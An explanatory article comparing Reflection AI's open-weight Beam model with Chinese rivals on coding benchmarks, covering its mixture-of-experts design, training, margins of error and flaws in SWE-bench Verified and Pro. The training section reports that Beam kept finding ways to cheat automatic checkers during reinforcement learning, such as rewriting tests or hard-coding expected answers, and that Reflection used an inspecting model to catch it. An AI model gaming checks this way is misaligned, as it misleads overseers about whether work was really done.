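# Reflection AI's Beam benchmark scores compared with Chinese open-weight models

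## Beam and the Chinese models it is measured against

Beam is a large language model from Reflection AI, a US company that announced it on 5 October 2026 and released it on 16 October. It is Reflection's first open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. Reflection built Beam mainly for coding and for agentic work, in which a model works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Reflection wants to attract US companies that use Chinese models. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and many US companies use them because they cost less, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

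In October, Reflection AI published a scorecard of benchmark results for Beam and seven rival models. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from Nvidia, are American. The other five are Chinese and are harder competition: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba, and V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek.

Reflection is young but well funded. *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* reports that the company raised $2 billion, and Turing Post puts its April 2026 valuation at $25 billion. Reflection rents computing power from SpaceX under a deal worth up to $6.3 billion and from Nebius under one worth more than $1 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch counts about 230 staff, up from roughly 60 a year earlier. Reflection describes its team as researchers who worked on Google's PaLM and Gemini language models, on AlphaGo, which plays Go, and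 on AlphaCode, which writes programs.

### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. To generate text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, and its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 1 million tokens. Beam handles only text, so a user who wants help with an image has to describe it in words.

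The model's predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, mentions that people often describe them as the model's brains. A company that keeps its weights private can sell access only through its own servers. Once the weights are public, other organisations can host and modify the model.

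Beam has 501.3 billion total parameters. A computer running Beam has to store all of them, but it uses only 23.4 billion, called the active parameters, to process any one token. This is possible because Beam has a mixture-of-experts design. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the arithmetic.

Each token passes through 52 layers. Three of these run in full for every token. Each of the other 49 contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The router sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores, so different tokens may go to different experts. The layer then combines the eight outputs, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

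Each expert has about 39 million parameters (three grids of 5,120 by 2,560 numbers), so the 256 experts in each of the 49 layers hold about 493 billion in total, nearly the whole model. Each token uses only eight experts per layer, which together hold 15.4 billion parameters. Another 8 billion or so sit outside the experts, many of them in the attention mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. These count as active for every token, which brings the active total to 23.4 billion.

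Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all of them must be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, Beam takes up about a terabyte. Active parameters roughly determine how much computation each token takes. A mixture of experts therefore needs little computation for its size, but it still needs a lot of memory. The full Beam model is too large for an ordinary laptop, and Reflection ran it on four or eight data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, in its own serving tests.

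### How Reflection trained Beam

In the first stage, pretraining, Reflection trained Beam to predict the next token across 23.8 trillion tokens of text. About 13.7 trillion of those were unique, and the run went through the code and scientific text a little over twice on average. Code made up 35 per cent of the mixture, and science, technology and mathematics another 24 per cent. The run took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

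An intermediate training stage then extended the context window. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection trained on sequences of at most 512,000 tokens and then found that the model also coped with 1 million on RULER, a test of how well models find and use information in long texts. Reflection therefore tested the second half of the window but did not train on it, and a buyer with million-token documents would want to test it too.

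Reinforcement learning came next, and Reflection put the most hardware into it. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. If the task is to fix a software bug, for example, the model reads and edits files and runs commands, and then an automatic checker tests whether the bug is gone. Engineers call one complete attempt a rollout. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the software compares them and reinforces what the better ones did.

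That comparison doesn't work when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because no attempt is better than the others. Reflection therefore removed tasks that were too easy, too hard or broken, which cut the pool from several million to nearly one million. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at these tasks, or about a hundred per task, over four weeks on 10,500 GB300 GPUs. Half of the attempts finished within about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. Reflection believes this was among the largest reinforcement learning runs by any lab that releases its models openly. The run used more GPU time than Beam's pretraining.

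A model can get a high score from an automatic checker without doing good work, by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the answers they expect. Reflection had another model inspect the final code of passing attempts, and any that looked like cheating lost their credit for correctness. Beam kept finding new tricks during the run, so Reflection kept updating the inspecting model's instructions to catch them. The reward also penalized long answers, and much of Reflection's case for Beam's efficiency rests on that penalty.

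Alongside this, Reflection trained a separate version of the model on safety, teaching it which requests to refuse. It then combined the two versions by distillation, in which a single model wrote its own answers and learned to bring them closer to what the two specialised versions would have written. This combined model is the Beam that people can download.

### Announcement and release

On 5 October, Reflection gave some users from a waiting list access to Beam and published a blog post with tables and charts, but there was nothing to download. Park (2026) pointed out in *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*, a detailed Korean summary of the announcement, that the post was the only evidence anyone had at that point. Reflection promised the weights, a technical report, a model card (a document that describes a model and its limits) and a set of developer tools before the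 end of the month.

Reflection AI released Beam's weights on 16 October under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model with very few conditions. A day earlier, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, a larger American open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, under stricter terms. According to Marshall's comparison, Meta requires products that use its model to display its name, and companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to it.

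Besides the weights, Reflection published compressed versions of Beam that trade some quality for lower hardware needs, code for adapting the model to particular uses, and tools for measuring how such changes affect its abilities and safety, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). It also released a drafter, a much smaller model that speeds up text generation by predicting several tokens ahead for Beam to check in one pass.

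The technical report came late, in November. It is about 150 pages long and covers the data, training and tests in far more detail than the October post. Its scores for Beam also differ from the post's on most of the benchmarks, by up to three points in either direction, so anyone quoting a Beam score should say which document it comes from.

### The five Chinese models

Reflection classes all five Chinese models as open-weight. The sizes below are from Reflection's technical report, and Reflection took them from the makers' published specifications.

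| Model | Maker | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June or July 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 17 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | by 5 October 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | by 5 October 2026 | 748 billion | 16 billion |
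| Beam | Reflection AI | 16 October 2026 | 501.3 billion | 23.4 billion |

Accounts differ on whether Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June or July, but either way the model was at least two months old when Reflection announced Beam. The table's date for Kimi K3 is the day Moonshot unveiled it; the company planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. For Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the table gives the date of Reflection's scorecard, which already included both.

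Some sources list GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters instead of 744 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, traces the larger figure to a count of the parameters in the downloadable files. The smaller is the figure Z.ai gave for GLM-5, an earlier model of the same design. The figure of 40 billion active parameters also comes from GLM-5, and SemiAnalysis found no Z.ai page with an active count for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. The difference of about 1 per cent in the total hardly matters. The active count matters more, because Reflection uses it to estimate the computation for each token.

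DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is structured differently from the other models. Of its 748 billion parameters, 196 billion belong to a separate component that the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls conditional memory. The remaining 552 billion are in the main network, which is close to Beam's total. The model uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text and 8 billion when processing a prompt.

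Beam AI, an unrelated software company, notes that Beam's Apache 2.0 licence gives the model little advantage over GLM-5.2, which has an MIT licence. MIT is one of the most permissive licences.

### Why GLM-5.2

Reflection describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 and as approaching Qwen3.8-Max on coding and agentic tasks. Constantin (2026) put the GLM-5.2 comparison in the headline of an article published on the day of the announcement, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 at first seems an odd target, because Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3, which the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored by 18 August, seven weeks before Reflection's post.

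Timing probably explains part of the choice of GLM-5.2. It was the top open model when it came out, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Beam took about two months to train, so the work must have begun by early August, when GLM-5.2 was still an obvious model to aim at.

The main reason for comparing Beam with GLM-5.2 is probably that the comparison suits Reflection's argument. Beam has about two thirds of GLM-5.2's total parameters and a little under 60 per cent of its active ones, so if the two score about the same, Reflection can offer similar results from a smaller and cheaper model. That argument is harder to make against GLM-5.3. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it should need the same memory and computation per token, yet by Park's reading it beat Beam in every row of the October scorecard where both had a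 result. Reflection would have to argue that a weaker model is worth having because it costs less to run. That may well be true for plenty of buyers, but it is harder to say in an announcement. To its credit, Reflection printed GLM-5.3's scores in the same table.

Reflection also acknowledged in its October post that Kimi K3 was ahead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* repeats that "frontier open models like Kimi K3 remain ahead on raw capability" and places Beam's advantage in how few tokens it needs. The admission does Reflection little harm, since Kimi K3 uses more than four times as many active parameters and Beam would not be expected to match it.

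Beam compares less favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has fewer active parameters and led Beam in seven of the nine rows where both had scores. Beam also uses about one and a half times as much computation per generated token as DeepSeek's model, by Reflection's own method of estimation.

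## The published scores and how to read a gap between them

Each coding score on Reflection's scorecard is the percentage of a test's tasks that a model solved. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses command-line tasks, and DeepSWE v1.1 uses other software engineering tasks. The day after Reflection announced Beam, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) compared Beam's results on two of these tests with those of three Chinese models. The table adds Beam's score on SWE-bench Verified.

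| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 44.4 | 44.0 | – | 74.2 |

A dash marks a figure that Pogorelec's article does not give, though Reflection may have published one. The article has no scores for GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's 74.2 is Beam's 44.4 plus the 29.8-point gap given in the article.

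On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Beam scores 80.1, which is 0.9 points behind GLM-5.2 (81.0) and 8.2 points behind Kimi K3 (88.3). Beam's similar score of 80.9 is from SWE-bench Verified, and using it here by mistake would make Beam and GLM-5.2 look only 0.1 points apart.

Beam's two gaps to GLM-5.2 are each under one point and go in opposite directions, while its gaps to the other two models range from 8 to 30 points. Reflection's own scores for Beam changed by up to three points between the October post and the November technical report. Some of that change may come from the model itself, because Beam was still in final evaluation when the post came out and the released weights may differ from those Reflection had tested. But if a company's scores for its own model can change by three points in a few weeks, a lead of 0.4 or 0.9 points needs a close look.

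### What can differ behind two scores in one row

Who runs a test can affect the score. Writing about Reflection's compute comparison, Pogorelec reports that the scores for competing models came from two other companies, Artificial Analysis and DataCurve, so the comparison combines results from different testers. A company testing its own model can spend weeks finding the settings that suit the model. An outside tester usually runs dozens of models with one set-up, which is more even-handed but may suit some of them badly.

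The Terminal-Bench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were also public by August, about two months before Reflection announced Beam. Both were reported as results from a harness called Terminus-2. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. It determines, for example, how much of a long error message the model receives and what happens when the model writes a command in the wrong format. The same model can therefore score differently on different harnesses.

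GLM-5.2 is an example. Ornith (2026), a developer of open-weight models, put GLM-5.2 at 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it announced its own Ornith-1.5 model in August. That is 1.7 points above the figure on Reflection's scorecard. The higher score comes from Claude Code, the coding tool made by Anthropic, and the lower one from Terminus-2. Scores in both harnesses are available for three other models too:

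| Model | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-397B | 86.1 | 85.2 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | 78.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | 82.7 | 81.8 | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | +1.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 comes second of the four in one harness and last in the other, even though its own maker built the latter. GLM-5.2 goes from last to second. Some of these changes could be chance, but no fixed correction would convert a score from one harness to the other, because the models do not all move in the same direction.

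In its announcement, Ornith compared its model with the higher of each rival's two scores. This favors the rivals, but it means that a single sentence mixes scores from two harnesses.

How to read Beam's score depends on whether Reflection tested it in Terminus-2 or in a harness Beam was trained on. If Reflection used Mirror CLI, Beam was tested with the same tools it was trained with, and the score would fairly show what a customer using Mirror CLI can expect. But it would be a poor basis for ranking Beam against GLM-5.2, because the two are only 0.9 points apart and GLM-5.2's score moves by nearly twice that when the harness changes.

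### Effort, time and attempts

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports scores for two widely used models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at several effort settings on the same tests. Noeri sells customised models and published these figures to show that its own product does better. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of business operations, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.1 per cent at low effort and 35.8 at the maximum, while the cost per task rose from about 7 cents to 39. On PRBench, which covers finance and law, raising the setting from low to the second-highest added 3.3 points and roughly quadrupled the cost.

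Most of the score differences between one effort setting and the next were small enough to be chance. But neither model scored lower at a higher setting on those two tests or on a third test, on legal work, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. A company that reports its model's score at maximum effort can gain several points over a rival tested at a middle setting.

A tester who leaves every model on its default effort setting may be comparing one model at its highest setting with another at a lower one. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, defaults to its highest setting, according to a Hugging Face post that Marshall cites.

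More effort raises both the score and the number of tokens, so a chart of score against tokens is more informative than a score alone. Reflection's October post includes such a chart, which shows GLM-5.2 and two versions of Qwen3.8 among other models. As Marshall points out, the chart omits DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although that model has the highest score on both tests for which the table above lists its result.

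Time limits can affect scores on agentic tests, where a single task can take many steps. If the harness stops an attempt after an hour, a model on a slow server may fail a task it would have finished on a fast one. Such a limit would probably lower Beam's score only slightly on tasks like the ones it trained on, since few of its attempts there took that long, but it could lower the score of a slower or wordier model more.

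The version of the weights can also affect the score, so someone who runs one of Beam's compressed versions and gets 78 on SWE-bench Verified has not shown that Reflection's 80.9 was wrong.

A published score may come from one run or from an average of several. Beam's 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified must be an average of at least two runs, unless Reflection left some tasks out. The test has 500 tasks, so each one is worth 0.2 points, and a single run can produce 80.8 (404 tasks solved) or 81.0 (405 tasks) but not 80.9.

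### Margins of error for the three tests

Suppose two models had exactly the same harness, effort setting and time limit. Their scores would still depend on which tasks happened to be in the test. With a different set of 500 bugs of the same kind, each model would have scored slightly higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the formula is:

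standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each task counts as 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it does not. The variance, which measures how spread out the results are, is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the task. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is in the same units as the score.

For Beam on SWE-bench Verified, p is 0.809 and n is 500, so the standard error is √(0.809 × 0.191 / 500) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.4 points. Beam's result is therefore compatible with an underlying success rate of about 77.5 to 84.3 per cent on bugs of this kind.

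Terminal-Bench is a much smaller test. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks. If version 2.1 has the same number, Beam's score of 80.1 has a standard error of about 4.2 points and a margin of error of 8.3, which gives a range of roughly 72 to 88 per cent.

For the same number of tasks, the margin of error is wider on DeepSWE v1.1 than on Terminal-Bench, because p(1 − p) is largest when a model solves half the tasks and Beam's score of 44.4 is close to 50. The margin would be 9.7 points with 100 tasks and 4.4 points with 500.

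The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is a little optimistic. Several bugs may come from the same software project, and a model that handles that project's code well will tend to do well on all of them. When that happens, the true margins are somewhat wider.

A gap between two models has a larger margin than either score, since both scores can be off. If the errors are independent, the variances add up:

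standard error of the gap = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

For two models that each solve about 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.5 points, so the margin of error is about 5 points. If one model scores 81 and the other 84, the totals alone do not establish which is better.

The same formula also gives the number of tasks a test would need before a given gap exceeded its 95 per cent margin. This is convenient for judging the gaps on the scorecard because it does not require knowing each test's length.

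| Comparison with Beam | Test | Gap in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | DeepSWE v1.1 | 0.4 (Beam ahead) | about 118,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.9 (Beam behind) | about 15,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.2 (Beam behind) | about 150 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10.5 (Beam behind) | about 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSWE v1.1 | 29.8 (Beam behind) | about 20 |

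Agentic coding tests usually have hundreds of tasks at most, because each task needs its own working environment and a reliable checker. These two gaps between Beam and GLM-5.2 are therefore far too small to rank the models. Beam's 0.4-point lead on DeepSWE, for example, is not good evidence that it is better at that test. Reflection's description of Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 fits both rows, and it would be equally fair to call GLM-5.2 competitive with Beam.

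Neither chance in the choice of tasks nor a harness effect of the size in the table above can plausibly explain DeepSeek's 30-point lead on DeepSWE. The Terminal-Bench gaps are less certain. With 89 tasks, DeepSeek's lead would only just exceed its margin of error, and Kimi K3's would fall a little short. The test is too small to prove from the totals that Kimi K3 is the better model on such tasks, but Kimi K3 is still more likely than not to be better, and Reflection itself says Kimi K3 is ahead.

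The 30-point gap on DeepSWE is better evidence than the number of rows each model leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads Beam in seven of the nine rows, but if the two models were equally good and each row were a coin toss, one or the other would lead in at least seven about 18 per cent of the time.

### Comparing models task by task

Both models attempt the same tasks, but the calculation above treats their scores as if each model had been given its own random set. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better. This often gives a smaller margin of error.

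Take two hypothetical models on a 500-task test, with scores of about 80 per cent and a gap of 3.2 points, or 16 tasks. Treated as independent, the gap has a margin of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose that the models disagree on only 50 tasks, of which the better model solves 33 and the other 17. If b and c stand for these two numbers, the standard error of the gap is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

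With these numbers it is 1.4 points, which gives a margin of 2.8 points. The 3.2-point gap is now larger than that margin, although neither score has changed.

Pairing helps most when the models tend to fail on the same tasks. If they disagreed on 100 tasks and split them 58 to 42, the gap would again be 16 tasks, but the margin of error would be 3.9 points and the result would be inconclusive.

A paired comparison requires knowing which tasks each model solved, which a table of percentages doesn't show. Beam and GLM-5.2 are both available to download, so anyone with enough hardware could collect this data by running them in the same harness, which would also remove most of the differences in test conditions. Even then, the results probably wouldn't show which model is better on Terminal-Bench, because a 0.9-point gap is less than one of its 89 tasks.

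### What repeated runs can and cannot remove

A model picks each token partly at random, so it may fix a bug in one run and fail on the same bug in an identical run. Averaging the scores from several runs of the whole test reduces the effect of this randomness, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen for the test, since every run uses the same ones.

Noeri's figures make it possible to estimate how much each kind of error contributes. On Harvey LAB, a test of legal work, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.5 per cent in a single run at high effort, with a standard error of 2.8 points, and 18.0 per cent over three runs at medium effort, with a standard error of 2.3 points. If all the error came from randomness between runs, three runs would have reduced the standard error to 1.6 points.

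Let A be the part of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks and B the part that comes from randomness between runs. Three runs divide B by three and leave A alone:

A + B = 2.8² = 7.84

A + B/3 = 2.3² = 5.29

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2B/3 = 2.55, so B is about 3.8 and A about 4.0. Even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of √4.0, or 2 points. The estimate is rough because the published errors are rounded and the two results come from different effort settings. But it suggests that each source of luck accounts for about half of the variance in a single run, and that the first few runs provide most of the benefit of repetition.

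The balance will be different on coding tests, but the same reasoning applies to Beam. The 1.8-point standard error for SWE-bench Verified is for a single run and includes both kinds of luck. Reflection seems to have averaged at least two runs, so the true figure is probably a little lower. Repetition also does not correct for the harness or the effort setting. If one model gains three points because the harness suits it, averaging ten runs will make its score more precise but will not remove those points.

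## Scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project. Beam scored 80.9 on Verified and 65.5 on Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. Its Pro score was 3.4 points higher than GLM-5.2's.

### One task from start to finish

Each Verified task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) for which programmers have already written a working solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints an example from Django, a Python web framework that accepted usernames ending in a line break when it should have rejected them.

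The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It has to find the cause itself, usually by searching files and running code. In the Django task, the fault is in a pattern that describes which characters a username may contain. The pattern ends with a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break. The pattern appears on two lines, and a complete fix replaces the dollar sign on both with \Z, which matches only the very end.

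The model submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the Django task, such a test would check that Django rejects a username ending in a line break. Tests in the second group already passed before the fix and catch patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a partial fix scores the same as no patch.

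The programmers who made each original fix wrote the tests to check their own change, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. As a result, some tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023 with tasks from 12 Python projects, rejected correct fixes. Some of its issues were also too vague to have one right answer, and some tests failed only because of the operating system or the Python version.

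OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers looking at each one, and kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

### Beam's 80.9 beside other models

In February 2026, the best score any model had reached on Verified was 80.9. By June, that score only tied for fifth on a list of developer-reported scores in Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*. The table adds Beam and a small model that Ornith released in August.

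| Model | Maker | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 93.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 87.6 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | DeepSeek | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 80.6 |
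| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 80.4 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | Ornith | 79.0 |

Verified scores for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are hard to find, probably because companies were already dropping the test when those models came out. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's February report on an earlier model, still included Verified among its main results. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* page lists eight tests, including Pro but not Verified. In September, the coding company Cognition compared Kimi K3 with SWE-2, a model it had built on top of K3, but the results table in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) includes neither SWE-bench test.

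The closest substitutes in the table are two older models from the same families, Qwen3.7 Max at 80.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max at 80.6. Both are within half a point of Beam. Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are on Reflection's scorecard, would therefore probably score about as well as Beam or better, but this is only an inference from other models' scores.

### Why so many models score about 80

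Six of the models on Wombatech's June list score between 80.4 and 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified. That is a difference of two or three tasks out of 500, well within each score's margin of error of about 3.4 points. Ornith's small model, which has 3 billion active parameters, scores within 2 points of Beam on Verified, but Ornith reports 68.5 for it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, almost 12 points below Beam. Differences between models seem to be smaller on Verified than on other benchmarks.

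After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points in six months, from 74.9 to 80.9, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that the issue never mentions. One task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function named get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name will fail.

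In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention. One of these tasks is based on a change to SymPy, an algebra library, that fixed three problems in the same function. The description mentions only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

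These numbers help explain why scores cluster near 80 per cent. The o3 model consistently solved the 362 tasks outside the audit, and another 56 were difficult but sound. A model that solved all of these and none of the 82 faulty tasks would score 83.6 per cent (418 out of 500). Beam solved about 404. A good model therefore has very little room to improve before it needs to pass unfair tests.

Claude Fable 5 scored well above that point, at 95.0 per cent. It failed only about 25 tasks, so if it took the same version of the test, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. It may be unusually good at guessing from the surrounding code what the original programmers would have done, and the answers may also have been in its training data.

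### Contamination and OpenAI's withdrawal

The 12 projects and their fixes are public, so a model's training data may include both. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task, again from Django, requires a new setting named edit_only that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate Django version that introduced it (4.1).

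OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the solution and up to 15 turns to elicit what each model had memorized. A separate model judged how much each one reproduced, and for the strongest cases OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models had memorized at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for both patterns, with the correct line numbers, when given only the ID number of the username task described above. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library.

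On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It argued that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. OpenAI stood to gain from retiring the test, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time. But OpenAI had also created the test, and it published examples that anyone can check. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs the test itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

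OpenAI gave examples of memorized tasks but no count for each model, so scores can't be corrected for memorization. It probably affects Beam's score, because Reflection trained the model on a great deal of code, which very likely included projects as widely copied as Django. Its rivals' scores are probably affected too, and whichever model was trained on more of the fixes has an advantage of unknown size.

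The Verified score still has some use. It lets readers compare Beam with older models they already know, many of which have no results on newer tests. Weak models also still score low on Verified. Ornith reports 52.0 for Google's Gemma 4-31B, 27 points below Ornith's own model of similar size. A score of 60 would have been a clear warning about Beam. Beam's 80.9 passes that basic check, but a buyer choosing between Beam and a recent Qwen or DeepSeek model will learn almost nothing from it.

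The score has also been easy to check since 16 October, when Reflection released Beam's weights, because the tasks are public. But the result depends partly on which tasks are run. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. Leaving out the other 16 could by itself change a score of 80.9 to anything from 80.3 to 83.6, depending on how many of them Beam had solved.

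### How SWE-bench Pro differs

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test from the data company Scale AI. In both tests, a model receives a project and a description of the change to make, and hidden tests check its patch. Every Verified task is in Python, but Pro's tasks come from a wider range of software, including NodeBB, a web forum written in JavaScript, and Flipt, a tool written in Go for switching software features on and off.

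Pro's tasks are also larger. Many require adding a new feature, which takes more steps than a small bug fix like the one in Django. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), models that scored about 70 per cent on Verified initially scored only about 23 per cent on Pro.

To avoid unfair tests, Scale AI added a list of requirements to each task. The list describes parts of the original solution that the hidden tests may depend on, such as function names, so a model doesn't have to guess them.

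SWE-bench Pro has two protections against contamination. Some tasks come from private projects, whose code a model should never have seen. The public tasks come from projects with restrictive licences, which give AI companies a reason to leave the code out of their training data. OpenAI's own Pro results came from the 731 public tasks, which have only the weaker protection of the licences. In February, OpenAI tested whether models had memorized Pro tasks. It found some memorized tasks, but fewer than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

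On Reflection's October scorecard, Beam scores 65.5 on SWE-bench Pro and GLM-5.2 scores 62.1. The scorecard lists no Pro score for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, two of the models most likely to beat Beam, so its Pro scores don't show how Beam compares with the best open-weight models.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Criticism of Pro began the day after OpenAI recommended it. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. Its main complaint was that many tests were too lenient. For instance, a NodeBB task requires letting people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a patch could pass without adding the feature.

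One Flipt task requires a wrong answer. Flipt has a rule called "is not one of", which should be true when a value is not in a list. The test checks the value 3 against a list without a 3 and requires the answer "false". The Flipt programmers later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark had copied the test from before the correction.

Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* explains that the company followed OpenAI's advice anyway and used Pro to evaluate an earlier model. Other companies' scores on the public tasks also rose quickly, with the best going from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

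OpenAI later audited Pro much as it had audited Verified, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each flagged task by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

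Pro has many of the same faults as Verified, such as tests that are too strict or descriptions that leave out something the tests need. Some descriptions are wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the agents considered them the main problem in 4.1 per cent. Leniency was therefore a smaller factor in OpenAI's audit than in the LessWrong one, but both audits found a large share of Pro unreliable.

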